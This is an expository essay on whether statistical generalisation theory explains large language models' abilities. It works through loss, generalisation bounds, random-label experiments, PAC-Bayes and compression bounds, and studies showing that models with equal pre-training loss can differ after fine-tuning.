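# Does statistical generalisation explain what large language models do?

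## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. Models built this way can follow instructions, pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt and adapt to new uses with a little further training, although pre-training optimises them only to predict the next token.

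Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics concerned with when a model that does well on its training data will do equally well on new data from the same source. Language models predict new text about as well as the text they were trained on, but researchers disagree about whether this explains the models' other abilities. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in the position paper *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argued that it does not, because models that predict new text equally well can differ in those abilities. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that theory several decades old already explains most of what people find puzzling about how neural networks generalise. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Wilson also grants that neural networks remain poorly understood in many ways,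 and names learning from a prompt as one of the things that set them apart.

"Understanding" here means people's understanding of the models. The dispute does not depend on whether the models themselves understand anything.

### Loss and KL divergence

Suppose a source of text uses only three words, "rain", "sun" and "snow". After a particular context, the next word is "rain" 80% of the time, "sun" 10% and "snow" 10%. A model has learned these frequencies only roughly, and it gives "rain" a probability of 50% and the other two words 25% each.

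The model's loss on one word is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. This model's loss is 1 bit when the word is "rain" and 2 bits when it is either of the others, so its average loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. A model with no information about the next word would give each of the three a probability of one third, and its average loss would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

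No model can get to zero, because the source is partly random. One that matched the source exactly would still lose 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 3.32 = 0.92 bits on average. This floor is the entropy of the source. The KL divergence is the distance between a model's loss and the floor, here 1.2 − 0.92 = 0.28 bits. In general, for a source p and a model q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over everything the source can produce. Each term carries the weight p(x). A bad prediction about something the source produces once in a million times therefore adds very little, and a prediction about something it never produces adds nothing at all.

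For real text the calculation is the same, with the loss averaged over every position in a document and a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, for which blind guessing would give a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Developers track this number closely. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the losses of the company's base models on its internal code, under the equivalent name of log-perplexity. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. A real model's loss is easy to measure, but its KL divergence remains unknown because calculating it requires the entropy of the data, which OpenAI acknowledges nobody knows.

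### Three parts of the test loss

A model's loss on new text can be high for quite different reasons. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split it exactly:

test loss = irreducible error + approximation gap + generalisation gap.

The irreducible error is the loss the true source would have on the training text. The approximation gap is the model's training loss minus the irreducible error. It measures how far the model falls short of the true source on that text, whether because the network is too small or because training failed to find better parameters. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

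Suppose that a model's loss is 2.00 bits per token on its training text and 2.02 on new text, and that predicting with the source's own probabilities would give a loss of 1.70. The loss on new text then splits into 1.70 + 0.30 + 0.02. The last two parts add up to the KL divergence, apart from chance variation in which text was in the training set.

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the generalisation gap, which is 0.02 in this example. It does not limit the other two parts. This restricts what such a theorem can explain, because a model that has learned nothing can also have a small gap. A model that gives each of three words a probability of one third has a loss of 1.58 bits on both its training text and any new text, so its gap is exactly zero. A small gap shows that a model predicts well only when the training loss is also low.

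Finzi and colleagues observe that in language models that pass over their training text only once or a few times, the generalisation gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other two parts of the loss. Theory still needs to explain why the gap stays small as models grow, because a network with billions of parameters has room to memorise a great deal of text. If the gap shrank more slowly than the approximation gap, it would eventually dominate the test loss.

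### The simplest bound

The basic theorem is easiest to derive for an error rate, the share of predictions a model gets wrong, because this share always lies between 0 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the theorem this way in a few lines. The version below gives only an upper bound on the error, which removes a factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

Start with a single model that someone fixed before looking at the data, and test it on N independent examples. Its measured error is an average of N right-or-wrong outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of this kind, limits the chance that the measurement flatters the model by ε or more:

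P( true error − measured error ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2Nε²).

Training breaks the condition that the model came before the data, because it chooses a model for doing well on data it has already seen. If a thousand models answer ten yes-or-no questions by coin toss, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but that model still has only a 50% chance of getting an eleventh question right.

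The repair is to allow for every model that training could have chosen. If there are M of them, the chance that the data flatter at least one by ε or more is no greater than the sum of the M separate chances, which is M·e^(−2Nε²). Mathematicians call this step a union bound. Set that expression equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, all M models satisfy

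true error ≤ training error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ).

With a million possible models, 10,000 examples and a 1% risk of failure, ln M is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the margin is √(18.4 / 20,000), or about 0.03. This means that, with at least 99% probability, whichever model training picks will have an error on new data at most 3 percentage points above its training error. For a single model fixed in advance, the margin would be 1.5 points, so searching through a million candidates only doubles it. On this account, learning from data is possible because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, and so grows far more slowly than the number itself.

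The theorem is useful in ordinary practice. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a validation set of examples held back from training. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this is the same problem with a small M. With 20 versions and 10,000 held-back examples, the margin is just under 2 points.

The bound on true error shrinks faster as N grows if the model fits the training data perfectly. A model whose true error is above ε has probability at most e^(−εN) of making no mistakes on N independent examples. The same union bound then limits the true error of any model with no training errors to (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / N. In the example with a million models, this limit is 0.18%, compared with 3% from the general formula.

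The result for error rates extends to the loss if the margin is multiplied by the range of values the loss can take. But the loss has no upper limit, because it grows without end as the probability given to the right token approaches zero. Bounds for language models therefore need some way to cap it.

### When a bound is vacuous

A generalisation bound can be true but too weak to be informative. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. For a vocabulary of V tokens, random guessing gives a loss of log₂ V bits per token, or an error rate of 1 − 1/V. With three tokens, that is 1.58 bits, or an error rate of 67%.

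Neural networks cross this line if we count every possible network. A small network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can take 2 to the power of 16 million different forms, so ln M is about 11.1 million. With 10,000 examples, as before, the margin is 23.5, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The better rate for a faultless fit does not help, since it gives a limit above 1,000. Bringing the general margin below 1 would take more than five examples per parameter, and getting it back to 3 points would take around 6,000 per parameter.

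Generalisation is harder to guarantee for language models than for the small network above. Hoeffding's inequality needs independent examples, but the tokens within a document depend heavily on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues count a whole document as one example. According to Finzi and colleagues, modern language models have hundreds of parameters per training document, compared with a hundred per example in the small network.

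Such a network's actual generalisation gap may still be very small. The count covers every function the network could represent, including those that training would never reach, and the resulting bound must hold for any source of data, which is why Zhao calls worst-case counting insufficient for modern networks. Most sharper theorems give bounds of the same form. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes this form as the square root of the ratio of complexity to sample size, and the theorems differ in how they measure complexity.

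### Two senses of "generalise"

So far, "new data" has meant new samples from the same source. In everyday speech, "generalise" also covers the harder task of coping with a new kind of input.

Suppose someone trains a program to add pairs of two-digit numbers drawn at random. There are 8,100 such pairs, and a hundred thousand draws will very probably cover them all. A table with 8,100 entries would fit this data perfectly, and so would a program that adds column by column and carries. Neither would make mistakes on new draws from the same source, so both generalise perfectly in the statistical sense, and further testing on two-digit sums could not tell them apart. But given 48,213 + 7,906, the carrying program outputs 56,119, while the table has no entry for it.

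Statistical generalisation, the subject of the theorems above, is success on new samples from the same source as the training data. Success on five-digit sums is out-of-distribution generalisation, because the training source gives those inputs zero or almost zero probability. The two are harder to tell apart with language models than with sums. Pre-training text covers so much that a prompt that looks novel may resemble thousands of documents. A prompt made of ordinary sentences may also combine them in a way that no training document does.

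### What an explanation might deliver

The two adding programs also help to separate three things that people want from an explanation of a language model.

One is a guarantee about average loss. Classical learning theory supplies this for simple systems, and it would give the table and the carrying program the same guarantee. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that such bounds, though loose, help explain why networks often generalise better with more data, since the margin shrinks as N grows. This defence is fair but partial, because the same formula makes the margin grow with the number of parameters, and large networks have mostly not behaved that way.

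Explaining what a model does can also mean predicting what it will do with unfamiliar inputs before anyone tries them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls for a theory of deep learning that makes quantitative predictions that experiments could refute, and it puts accurate predictions of typical behaviour ahead of worst-case guarantees. The loss alone has a mixed record at this kind of prediction. OpenAI says that a remarkable range of abilities, from writing coherent paragraphs to doing advanced mathematics, followed from progress on the loss, but says in the same post that it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those losses.

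People may also want to know what produces the behaviour. For the adding program, they would want to know that the machine carries digits, and why training led to carrying when a table would have fitted just as well. Statistical theorists explain such outcomes in general by saying that training favours simple functions, but Simon and colleagues note that it is still unclear how that preference arises in real networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how the machine works, reverse-engineering trained networks to find the internal components that perform a computation.

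Achieving one of these does not achieve the others. For example, neither a complete wiring diagram of a network nor a tight bound on its average loss would by itself provide the other. Some of the disagreement comes from this. Wilson's claim that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation is about guarantees on new samples from the same source. One can accept all of it and still not know what a model will do with a five-digit sum.

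## 2016 to 2022: why standard bounds failed on neural networks, and what replaced them

A class is the set of all functions that one kind of model can represent. Counting its functions is the crudest way to measure its size, and it fails even for straight lines, because there are infinitely many. Statistical theorists therefore prefer to measure how flexibly a class can label data.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way with two labels. A straight line can split three points on a page into any two groups if they are not in a row. Any four points have at least one grouping that no line can produce, so lines have a VC dimension of 3. For a class with VC dimension d and N training examples, the gap between training error and true error is of the order of √(d ln N / N).

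Rademacher complexity measures the same kind of flexibility on a particular set of inputs. Each input gets a random label from a coin toss, and the function in the class that best matches these labels gets a score, from 0 if it matches half of them to 1 if it matches all of them. The Rademacher complexity is the average score over many rounds of tossing. In the form Wilson gives, the true error is at most the training error plus twice this average, plus a small term for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

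Neither number depends on the real labels or on which function training ends up choosing.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran essentially the coin-tossing test on real networks. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained several image classifiers with the same settings as for the real labels. The networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Because these labels had nothing to do with the photographs' content, nothing the networks learned could help them classify new photographs.

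| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small Alexnet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on real ones. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random noise, and the networks still reached zero training error. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When the CIFAR-10 labels were a mixture of real and random, the networks fitted both, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of guessing at random.

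The networks in the table were trained without explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage memorisation, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. These techniques help, but they do not account for the networks' success on real labels. Turning them all off on ImageNet lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

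A large enough network can memorise its training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2N + d weights can fit any labels on N inputs of d numbers each. They trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so about 102,000 weights would be enough. The networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

This makes any bound vacuous if its margin depends only on the class of functions, the inputs and the number of examples. Changing the labels changes none of these, so the margin is the same for real and random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of 0% and a true error of 90%. The bound must hold for random labels too, so its margin must be at least 90 points. The training error on real labels is also 0%, so the bound cannot guarantee a true error below 90%. Guessing achieves that, and the network's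 measured test error was 14%.

Calculating the bound directly gives the same answer, because a class that can match any sequence of coin tosses has a Rademacher complexity of 1, which already puts the bound above 100% error. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out explanations based on uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change if one example changes, because it also doesn't depend on the labels. They concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which such enormous models are simple.

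### Choosing among perfect fits

These networks are in the interpolation regime, where many different models fit the training data perfectly. Some of those models are useless on new data, but training on real labels produces one that works. A perfect fit alone therefore cannot explain why the trained model works on new data.

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that linear models pose the same puzzle. When a linear model has more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the setting with the smallest norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model of this type misclassified only 1.2% of new images. However, a smaller norm does not always mean a lower error. Preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the error to 0.6%.

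Many theorists responded by shrinking the class of networks a bound covered to those that training is likely to reach, such as networks whose weights stay near their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on N images from MNIST, updating the weights after each image. The test error fell in proportion to N^(−0.43), but the bounds grew in proportion to N^0.68. At those rates, 16 times as much data would cut the error to less than a third and raise the bound more than sixfold. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of images.

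Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that training error and true error be close for every model in the class at once. In one example, data points lie on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. A network learns to tell which sphere a point is on, and it classifies new points well. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point directly across to the other sphere and switched its label to match. Because the points are spread evenly over each sphere, the new dataset is exactly as probable as the original. The network misclassified every point in it, because its boundary between the classes bends around each training point. A new random point almost never falls in one of those bends.

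A uniform bound has to hold for nearly all datasets and for every model that training might produce from them. For each trained network, there is a dataset on which its error is 100%. Each of these datasets is also an ordinary training set, so they can't all be excluded as rare exceptions. The bound's margin must therefore be at least 1 − ε, even if it covers only models that training produces and all of them have a true error below ε.

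This result shows that uniform convergence can fail, but Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that ordinary deep networks have the same structure. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) bounds the error of a model that fits its data perfectly by using a surrogate, a related model that fits the training data less closely but belongs to a class where uniform convergence does hold.

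### Bounds that prefer some models to others

The more successful bounds do not treat all models alike. Before seeing the data, give each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The simple bound for M models divides the risk of failure δ equally among them. If model h gets the share P(h)·δ instead, the same argument gives each model its own margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

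true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ).

Setting P(h) = 1/M recovers the simple bound. Wilson calls the general version a countable-hypothesis bound because it allows infinitely many models, as long as they can be put in a list. The bound now depends on the weight of the model that training found, rather than the size of the class. The weights, known as the prior, need not be correct or reflect how training works, because a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

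One useful prior gives more weight to models with short descriptions. The compression method is fixed in advance, and the weight P(h) of a model h roughly halves with each extra bit in its compressed file. If the file has C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second term accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the file ends. The ideal measure of description length would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model. No general method can compute it, but the size of any compressed file gives an upper limit.

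Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained networks in a way that keeps this file small. They started from random weights, which a computer can regenerate from a short seed. Training adjusted only a limited set of numbers, each of which shifts the weights in a fixed random direction. They then rounded each number to one of a few values. Their best CIFAR-10 network of this kind used 3,500 numbers with seven possible values each. Storing these numbers takes at most 3,500 × log₂ 7 bits, or about 9,800 bits (1.2 KB).

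For this network, C ln 2 is about 6,810 and 2 ln C is 18. With a 5% risk of failure, ln(1/δ) is 3. The margin for 50,000 images is then √(6,831 / 100,000), or 26 points. If each weight were instead stored in 16 bits without compression, the margin would be more than 200 points.

Lotfi and colleagues used a tighter formula and bounded the error at 58.2%. Most of the gap between 26% and 58% must come from training images that the compressed network still gets wrong, which would be about a third of the training set. Allowing more bits would reduce those errors but widen the margin.

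Random labels make this bound vacuous, as they should. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or 20.3 KB, and almost no set of random labels can be compressed much below that. Anyone with the images and a network that fits the labels perfectly can recover every label, so the network's file cannot be much smaller either. A file of 20.3 KB gives a margin of 107 points. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, their bound was 100% no matter how many numbers training could adjust.

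*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) had already reported the first informative bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. It used a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers models drawn at random from a distribution Q and replaces ln(1/P(h)) with KL(Q‖P). This helps because describing a broad region of good weights takes fewer bits than specifying one point in it exactly.

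Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. After ordinary training, they searched for random noise that they could add to the weights without losing much accuracy, so that Q would be as broad as possible. For a network with 471,000 parameters, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144 and the bound on the error was 16.1%, while the noisy network's test error was about 3.4%. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, although the best available upper limits on VC dimension ran from 26 million to 187 million. When a 471,000-parameter network learned random labels, KL(Q‖P) rose to 201,131 and the margin to √(201,131 / 110,000), or 135 percentage points.

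These bounds were informative but loose, and they applied to the noisy networks rather than the original ones. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression to obtain bounds for networks of practical size, but described them as far from tight. Its bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%.

Lotfi and colleagues also report a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 error, which holds with 95% confidence. It is weak evidence for Wilson's case, although he cites it as a sign that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the training images, built the prior around that network, and computed the bound on the other 20%. The best result involved no further learning. The description is short only because the prior already contains what was learned, and the bound amounts to testing a finished network on held-back images. Lotfi and colleagues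 make this criticism themselves, and argue that bounds like the 58.2% one are more useful for explaining why networks generalise.

### Wilson's case that no rethinking was needed

In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), Zhang and colleagues restated their position and argued that a measure can explain generalisation only if it differs between real and randomised data. Wilson replied in 2025 that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds pass this test, as the figures from Dziugaite and Roy confirm, and that these bounds supply the formal measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues had found missing.

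The idea behind Wilson's reply is the soft inductive bias. A hard bias rules some functions out, for example by allowing only straight lines and parabolas. A soft bias allows every function but prefers some of those that fit the data equally well. Wilson's example is a polynomial of order 150, trained to minimise

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. The penalty grows quickly with j, so the model uses high powers of x only when lower ones cannot fit the data. Points on a straight line produce a straight line. Points that are pure noise produce a wild curve that passes through all of them. The polynomial can therefore memorise noise and still generalise from structured data, as the networks did.

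Wilson also repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment, in work with Pavel Izmailov published as *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), using a Gaussian process. This is a much older type of model that defines probabilities over functions directly and has no layers of learned features. It fitted all the altered labels and still did reasonably well on new images, though its accuracy declined steadily as the share of altered labels rose. Its marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the training labels before being fitted to them, also fell. The marginal likelihood corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound.

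These reproductions show that models other than neural networks can both memorise noise and generalise from real data. Zhang and colleagues had accepted part of this in 2016, when they reported that a simple kernel method on raw CIFAR-10 pixels could fit the training labels exactly and reach 46% test error. Wilson's larger claim, that generalisation never needed rethinking, is right about the mathematics, since PAC-Bayes bounds date from the 1990s. But Dziugaite and Roy, prompted by the random-label experiment, were the first to show that these bounds give informative numbers for large modern networks. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation after years of work by many researchers.

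Wilson argues that neural networks are distinguished mainly by representation learning, not by their ability to memorise noise. A polynomial combines fixed functions, the powers of x, whereas a network learns from data which functions to combine, and so learns which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle can represent them similarly. Wilson says it is not entirely clear why networks learn such representations so efficiently.

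Wilson also singles out in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt without changing its parameters. Older models do something similar in a narrow way, since a Gaussian process can make predictions from new data without changing its settings. Wilson calls the range of tasks on which transformers can do this unprecedented, and notes that language models trained on text can make competitive forecasts of numerical time series. He also lists mode connectivity, the finding that separately trained copies of a network are joined by paths through parameter space along which the training loss stays close to zero, even though the networks along the way make different predictions.

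### Why training finds compressible models

Under a compression bound, a model that fits its training data and has a short description will probably do well on new data from the same source. The bound does not imply that training will find such a model. Wilson presents it as a strength that the bound holds for any optimiser and that the prior need not match the model's actual inductive biases. But because the bound is so general, it gives no information about how training arrived at the model. Dziugaite and Roy likewise left it to future work to explain why ordinary training ends in broad regions of good solutions.

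Wilson's explanation is that, among all the settings of the weights that fit the data, those that generalise well may take up far more room than those that do not, so almost any search would find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until some fitted the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Lotfi and colleagues' bounds for one CIFAR-10 network are compatible with this, since they were nearly the same with the usual randomness in training (74.7%) as without it (75.3%). This evidence suggests that good generalisation does not require any special property of the optimiser. It does not explain why good solutions take up so much room, which must depend on the architecture and the data.

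It is also unclear how a network's size affects its compressibility. Wilson holds that larger networks are more biased towards compressible solutions and can even take up less memory after training, though he calls the reason an open question. But when Lotfi and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network, its size under their compression method slowly grew and the bound got worse. Their best bound came from a network with only slightly more parameters than training images. This conflicts with practice, where larger networks tend to generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that better compression might remove the conflict, and some later bounds for language models do improve with size.

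*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for models with enough capacity to overfit, no bound computed from the training data and the trained model alone can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every source of data. A tight bound therefore has to rely on some assumption about the algorithm or the data. Simplicity is one such assumption, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that it has no ultimate justification, even in the idealised theory that weights every possible program by its length. On this view, researchers still have to work out what neural networks assume, a task that studies of what training favours have taken up.

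Compressibility is not necessary for generalisation either, as the two programs for adding two-digit numbers show. The lookup table takes about 61,000 bits without further compression. With 100,000 training sums and a 1% risk of failure, the compression bound for programs with no training errors limits the table's error to 42%, although its true error is zero. The limit for a carrying program of 2,000 bits would be 1.4%. A bound on the whole class would give both programs the same limit, but the compression bound gives a lower limit to the one that can also add longer numbers.

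## 2022 to 2023: equal pre-training loss, unequal abilities

The lookup table and the carrying program have the same loss on two-digit sums and differ only on other inputs. Two models can also give the same output for every possible input and still behave differently after further training. This matters for language models because, before releasing them, developers usually fine-tune them, which means training them further on examples of a particular use.

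### One function, two sets of parameters

The model f(x) = w₁·w₂·x has two parameters. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them. Each is then fine-tuned on a single example, with input 1 and target 2, using the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 2)². The slope of this loss is (w₁w₂ − 2)·w₂ with respect to w₁ and (w₁w₂ − 2)·w₁ with respect to w₂. Since w₁w₂ − 2 is −1 at both settings, one gradient descent step with learning rate 0.01 adds 0.01·w₂ to w₁ and 0.01·w₁ to w₂.

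In one step, the first model moves from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01), and its output rises from 1 to 1.02. The second moves from (10, 0.1) to (10.001, 0.2), and its output rises from 1 to 2.00. The second model has then almost finished the task, while the first has barely started.

Reizinger and colleagues call this "parameter non-identifiability". The data may determine which function a model computes but not which parameters compute it, and the parameters affect what the model learns next. Neither setting is better in general. With a step size of 0.03, the first model reaches 1.06, while the second overshoots to 4.00 and ends up twice as far from the target as it started.

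### Models at the lowest possible loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in language models in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text, so they pre-trained on three artificial sources whose exact probabilities they could calculate. One was a random grammar with 200 words, which builds each sentence as a tree of phrases. Another was a hidden Markov model, which moves through a chain of unobserved states and emits a word at each. The most realistic was OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens.

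Liu and colleagues' models learned to fill in a hidden token from the text on both sides of it, instead of predicting the next token. Liu and colleagues coined the term "saturation regime" for when a model's output equals the true probabilities. Every model in this regime has the same loss. Reizinger and colleagues later adopted the term and applied it to a wider set of abilities.

The researchers tested models trained on text from the grammar and the hidden Markov model on how a sentence had been generated, for example which type of phrase a stretch of words belonged to. They tested models trained on OPT's output on natural text, where the tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive and whether a sentence answered a question. Most of the results come from a linear probe, which means the researchers froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its internal activations.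 The score therefore reflects how accessible the relevant information is inside the network.

Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones did better than smaller ones by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on OPT's text. When training continued after the loss had stopped falling, accuracy rose a further 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 on the hidden Markov model.

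Liu and colleagues also tried to make a model worse without raising its loss. During pre-training, they repeatedly fitted a classifier to the network's activations and then adjusted the network to make that classifier fail on other examples. For comparison, they used the true probabilities as the activations, as if the network were a lookup table. The results table is for the grammar, where the lowest possible loss is 3.196.

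| Model | Loss | Accuracy on 32-word phrases | Accuracy on 16-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The 0.002 difference in loss between the ordinary and adversarial models is unlikely to explain the 7-point difference in their accuracy, because the lookup table has a perfect loss and the worst accuracy. A change in the data cannot explain it either, since the test sentences came from the same grammar as the pre-training text.

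Comparisons between small and large networks seem less clean because their architectures differ. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by embedding the small network in a larger one. They duplicated each unit and halved the weights, so that two copies together passed on the same signal as the original unit. They set the output weights of any added layers to zero, so the connections that bypass each layer carried the signal through unchanged. The enlarged network computes exactly the same function as the small one. Training the large network from scratch could therefore have reached the small network's solution, but it produced one that worked better on the later tasks.

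On the grammar, probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% across networks compared in this way. Reizinger and colleagues describe this gap as a difference after fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues measured it with a linear probe, so the networks' activations must already differ before any further training of their parameters. In the two-parameter example, the only internal value, w₁x, is ten times larger in one model than in the other, but a linear probe could use either equally well.

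### Flatness

Liu and colleagues proposed that the better models lie in flatter regions of the loss. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up how sharply the loss curves upwards as each parameter changes on its own. Adding a little random noise to all the parameters raises the loss, on average, in proportion to the trace. For the two-parameter model, trained to output 1 for an input of 1, the trace is w₁² + w₂², which equals 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

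In the experiments, flatter models did better. The trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the networks grew, and their accuracy rose by 10 points. On phrases of eight words, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the adversarial model.

Liu and colleagues also proved that training can favour flat solutions even after the loss has reached its minimum. Text is partly random, so each new batch of examples still moves the parameters, most strongly in the directions where the loss curves most. If the best solutions form a smooth connected surface and the steps are very small, the parameters gradually drift along the surface towards flatter regions as a result. In the two-parameter model, random errors in the targets would slowly move the parameters from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1) without changing the average output.

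It is less clear that flatness causes the better performance. Model size, training time and the adversarial objective all change many properties of a network besides flatness. In the two-parameter model, the trace can also vary fiftyfold without changing what a probe could extract. Liu and colleagues did prove a direct link in one small case, a single-layer transformer that fills in a missing bracket in a balanced string. Its flattest perfect solution compares the numbers of left and right brackets, a method that carries over to unbalanced strings. Other perfect solutions combine random features that need not carry over. Liu and colleagues say a proof for more general settings would probably need new mathematical tools.

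### Depth and width

In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) had already found a mismatch between loss and later performance in models trained on real web text. They pre-trained and fine-tuned more than 200 transformers of different shapes and sizes, from 5 million to 30 billion parameters. Loss depended mainly on size, but performance after fine-tuning also depended strongly on shape, and deep, narrow networks tended to do better than shallow, wide ones.

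For example, the standard XL model has 24 layers and a loss of 1.487. A version with 32 layers has a slightly higher loss, 1.500, but it averages 85.4 on three sets of language tasks, compared with 84.4 for the standard model. Two smaller models, with 20 and 22 layers, have the same reported loss, 1.798. The deeper one scores 1.2 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but 0.7 points lower on the related set GLUE, so the evidence from this pair is weak.

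*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a similar case with a more recent design. Two models were trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow layers. The 64-layer model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tasks. These comparisons are less controlled than those of Liu and colleagues, since the losses are not equal and the models do not compute the same function, but they show that the mismatch also occurs outside artificial languages.

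### Better base models that fine-tune worse

Developers often train small models on far more text than would make the best use of a given computing budget, because small models are cheaper to run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that this extra training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each on instruction-following examples. For each version, they chose the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that worked best.

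Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily as it was trained on more text. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

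They studied the cause in models of 15 to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, the loss rose more in models that had trained for longer. At first, the improvement from extra training outweighed this growing sensitivity, but eventually it did not. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Tuning the rate carefully prevented the damage on some tasks but not others.

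This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models benefited from extra training. Springer and colleagues consider the results compatible, because Liu and colleagues continued training after the loss had converged, which rarely happens with web-scale text.

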